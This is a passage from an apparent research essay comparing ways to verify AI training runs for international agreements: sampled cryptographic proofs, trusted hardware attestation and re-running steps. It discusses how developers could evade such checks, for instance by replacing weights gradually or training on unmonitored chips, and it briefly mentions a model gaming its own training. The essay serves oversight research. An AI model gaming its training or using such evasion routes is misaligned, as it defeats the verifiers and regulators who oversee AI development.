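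A verifier could make such a replacement harder by checking at every step that no weight moved further than the optimizer normally moves it. This check uses only the weights, not the tokens, so it takes much less work than proving the step. A cheating developer would then have to replace the weights gradually. If that took at least 1,000 steps, proving 300 sampled steps would have a 26% chance of catching it, instead of 0.03%. The check would not help against a developer who trains normally on undeclared data, because those updates look like any others.

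The developer has to commit to every training step because it must not know in advance which ones the verifier will check. On one A100, Liang and colleagues needed 124 to 142 seconds per billion parameters to commit to a model's weights with elliptic curves. For a model with a trillion parameters, that is about 37 hours of GPU time per step. Over a million steps, it is 4,200 GPU-years, or 11% of the run. Committing to Adam's two running averages per weight as well raises this to about 32%. The commitments alone could therefore add as much overhead as confidential mode. Ordinary hashes would take far less computation, but the proof of each sampled step would then have to cover the hashing too.

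To prove a step, the developer also needs the weights and optimizer state from just before it, which take up 12 TB for a trillion parameters at 12 bytes each. Saving them at every step of a million-step run would take 12 million TB. The developer could instead save them every thousand steps and recompute from the last save, but would then have to repeat about 500 steps on average to reach each sampled step. For 300 sampled steps, that is 15% of the run.

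The verifier would do better to draw the samples during training. As soon as the developer has committed to a step, the verifier uses a public random number to decide whether to check it. The developer then deletes the state unless the step was picked. The probability of catching a false step stays the same, because the developer must still decide whether to cheat before the draw. The 300 saved states take up only 3,600 TB.

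### How fast provers are improving

Supporters of proofs can reply that these overheads will fall. Reducing the overhead from 100,000 to ten would take four years if provers became ten times faster every year, and 13 years if they became twice as fast every year. An overhead of ten is still larger than an eightfold slowdown, although the developer could produce the proof after releasing the model. Sampled proofs need less progress, since an overhead of 1,000 would bring the work of proving 300 samples down to 0.3 times that of the training run. Provers would reach that overhead in two years at the faster pace and almost seven at the slower one.

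The best record of fast improvement comes from Ethereum, a blockchain whose developers want to prove that each block of transactions was processed correctly. In the Ethereum Foundation post *Shipping an L1 zkEVM #2*, Kadianakis (2025) reports that the time to prove a block fell from 16 minutes to 16 seconds and the cost fell by a factor of 45. The post is inconsistent about how long this took, but it seems to have been about a year or less.

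The number of GPUs needed to keep up with the blockchain fell too. Early in 2025, one system proved 94% of blocks within 12 seconds on 160 RTX 4090 GPUs, and by October another needed 64 of the newer RTX 5090s, according to MEXC's *Ethereum's Pico Prism zkVM Achieves 99.9% Real-Time Proving Efficiency* (2025). *Proving Ethereum in Real Time on 4 GPUs* (Yi Sun, 2026) describes a system from the vendor Axiom that proved 99% of blocks within 9.7 seconds on four RTX 5090s in July 2026. The number of GPUs therefore fell 40-fold in at most 19 months, or at least tenfold a year, partly because the newer cards are faster.

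Axiom's figures suggest a similar pace of improvement over a shorter period. *Faster Real-Time Proving with OpenVM 2.0 Beta* (Yi Sun, 2026) reports that its system took 4.4 seconds per block on 16 GPUs in April 2026. By July it took 2.4 seconds on the same number of GPUs. At that rate, it would become about eight times as fast over a full year.

Proofs of training may not improve this quickly. The Ethereum systems prove arbitrary programs one processor instruction at a time, which left a lot of waste to remove. Systems for neural networks already avoid most of that waste by treating a matrix product as a single operation. Yi Sun attributes the latest Ethereum gain largely to running the program faster on the CPU before proving it. Training already runs on highly optimised software, so this kind of improvement would hardly help.

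Proofs of inference have improved quickly as well. Solberg estimates that Sable is 40 to 64 times faster than *zkLLM*, a system from 2024, which implies a six- to eightfold speedup per year. Some of this comes from a newer GPU and from giving up zero knowledge. For proofs of training runs that update every weight, the best rate dates from 2023. The lack of a faster result since then may be due more to how few people work on the problem than to its difficulty, but it doesn't support a forecast of tenfold improvement per year.

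Provers may also have to give up some of this speed for security. Kadianakis writes that many of the fast Ethereum systems rely on unproven mathematical conjectures, and that researchers have recently disproved some of them. A system advertised with 100 bits of security might have only 80, which would make an attack about a million times easier. The Ethereum Foundation asked for 128 bits of provable security by the end of 2026. Axiom's July version had 100, and Axiom advised against using it in production.

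Specialised proving chips could speed up only the parts of the work they cover. In *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*, about 35% of the prover's time goes into generating the values to be proved, 28% into polynomial arithmetic and 30% into commitments and related checks. A chip that did the last two instantly would make this prover only 2.4 times faster. A much larger gain would require a chip that speeds up nearly everything, including data movement.

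Another idea is to design proofs that use the approximate arithmetic AI chips are good at. *Delegating Computation with Approximate Arithmetic* (2026) develops interactive proofs that do this. If they became practical, they could avoid both the slow field arithmetic and the mismatch with floating-point training. For now they are theoretical. Under the paper's formula, one of the tests must be repeated about 300 × m²⁹ times, where m is a parameter of the construction, which is about 160 billion times even for m = 2.

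Meanwhile, training keeps getting faster. Epoch AI attributes the growth in training compute to more chips, longer runs and better chips. More chips and longer runs leave the overhead unchanged, because they increase the work of training and proving by the same factor. Better chips raise the overhead if their extra speed is in the tensor cores. Suppose better chips make training 40% faster per GPU each year but don't speed up the field arithmetic used in proofs. If proof software improved tenfold each year, reducing the overhead from 100,000 times to ten times would take almost five years instead of four. If it improved twofold each year, the same reduction would take 26 years instead of 13.

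### The case for trusted hardware now

The main argument for trusted hardware is that it already exists and can attest to every step of the actual floating-point computation, not just a sample, with any optimizer and any model design. A 30% slowdown would add $210 million to a $700 million run, which is expensive but within the budget of a company that can spend that much on training. A regulator that insists on a cryptographic proof of full training will get no evidence for years.

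*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that this kind of verification is one to four years away. It describes the problem as solved in principle and the technology as very close to ready for production. There is some practical experience with smaller tasks. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) reports that the UK AI Security Institute has run a pilot of confidential safety evaluations with Anthropic and OpenMined.

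Trusted hardware could also be useful before there is enough of it for a whole run. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests that AI chips with built-in functions for verifying what they do could be used only to evaluate the finished model while they are scarce. With plenty of these chips, a data centre could keep verifiable records of most of its work, which could later help establish what happened in an incident such as a model's attempt to game its own training.

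### The case against relying on the chipmaker

Even with a slowdown of just 5%, confidential computing is useful for verification only if the verifier has reason to believe the hardware's signature. A cloud customer and its provider usually trust NVIDIA and Intel already, so this is a minor concern for them. The problem is serious when one government checks another, because the chipmaker is subject to the laws of one of them and the developer can attack the machines physically.

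*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* leaves open whether existing AI chips can be made secure enough or whether verification needs new ones. If new chips are needed, the case for trusted hardware now is much weaker, because the developer would first have to replace its cluster.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes a partial answer. Verification depends on secure boot, which lets a chip run only approved firmware, normally approved by the chipmaker. A verifier who distrusts the chipmaker might take over approval if the chipmaker's key is revoked. Inspectors could also put tamper-evident enclosures or cameras around the servers. These measures address malicious firmware and tampering by the owner, but they would not reveal a backdoor the chipmaker built into the circuits, so the verifier still has to trust the chip's design.

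A proof does not require trust in the hardware, so its enormous overhead does not rule it out for everyone. Someone who distrusts all the available hardware would rationally prefer a proof of something narrow, like Liang and colleagues' proof of a finished model's loss, to an attestation of the whole run.

### The case for re-running samples

Rerunning a training step takes less compute than any other way of checking it. Yonadav Shavit proposed a scheme of this kind in 2023, in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* Chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the weights held in their memory. The developer would keep enough information about each run to show an inspector how the run produced those weights, and the inspector could check this by repeating parts of the run. Governments would also track the supply of chips, so that nobody could train in secret on a large undeclared stock.

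Re-running 300 of the million steps takes 0.03% of the original computation, or about 12 GPU-years, which a thousand GPUs could finish in just over four days. Re-running 30,000 steps, enough to catch at least one of 100 false steps with 95% probability, would take 3%. No cryptographic proof has overhead nearly this low. The developer can also train on ordinary hardware, slowed only by hashing its weights and any measures needed to make the results repeatable.

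Verification is difficult because training runs are hard to repeat exactly. The verifier must either tolerate small deviations, which a cheater could exploit, or require deterministic training, which is hard with the tensor parallelism that frontier developers often use.

Sun and colleagues object to proof-of-learning, an older method based on recomputing steps. They consider its probabilistic guarantees too weak for questions of legitimacy. They also point out that it assumes a cheater wants to use less computation than honest training would take, whereas a developer hiding a backdoor may be willing to use more. This second objection has less force if the developer must commit to every step as it happens, because extra computation then doesn't help it pass off a false step as a true one. Even with such commitments, the method remains weak against rare cheating.

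The larger difficulty is secrecy. Liang and colleagues note that re-execution assumes an auditor who can repeat the training, and that auditor needs the secret weights and data. The obvious solution is to re-run the training inside a TEE, which again requires trust in hardware, but in much less of it. The two sides would need to agree on perhaps a thousand GPUs rather than the 100,000 in the developer's own data centre. They could choose these at random from ordinary stock, keep them in a jointly guarded building and disconnect them from the internet. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* similarly suggests re-running parts of training and comparing the hash of the resulting weights with the hash of the weights in use, and it warns that this would be easier to fake without TEEs.

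All three approaches apply only to runs that the developer has declared. backslashN worries that Anthropic's figure of 10²⁶ FLOP is bad for agreements that rely on monitoring compute, because a dangerous model might soon need so little compute that a developer could train it on unmonitored chips. Nesov replies that this depends on how much compute the more dangerous capabilities need, and guesses that matching Anthropic's Fable 5.0 would still require about 10²⁶ FLOP with the latest training methods. That would take a month on the 100,000-GPU cluster and less than ten months on 10,000 GPUs. An undeclared cluster of 10,000 GPUs would produce no attestations, commitments or samples to check.
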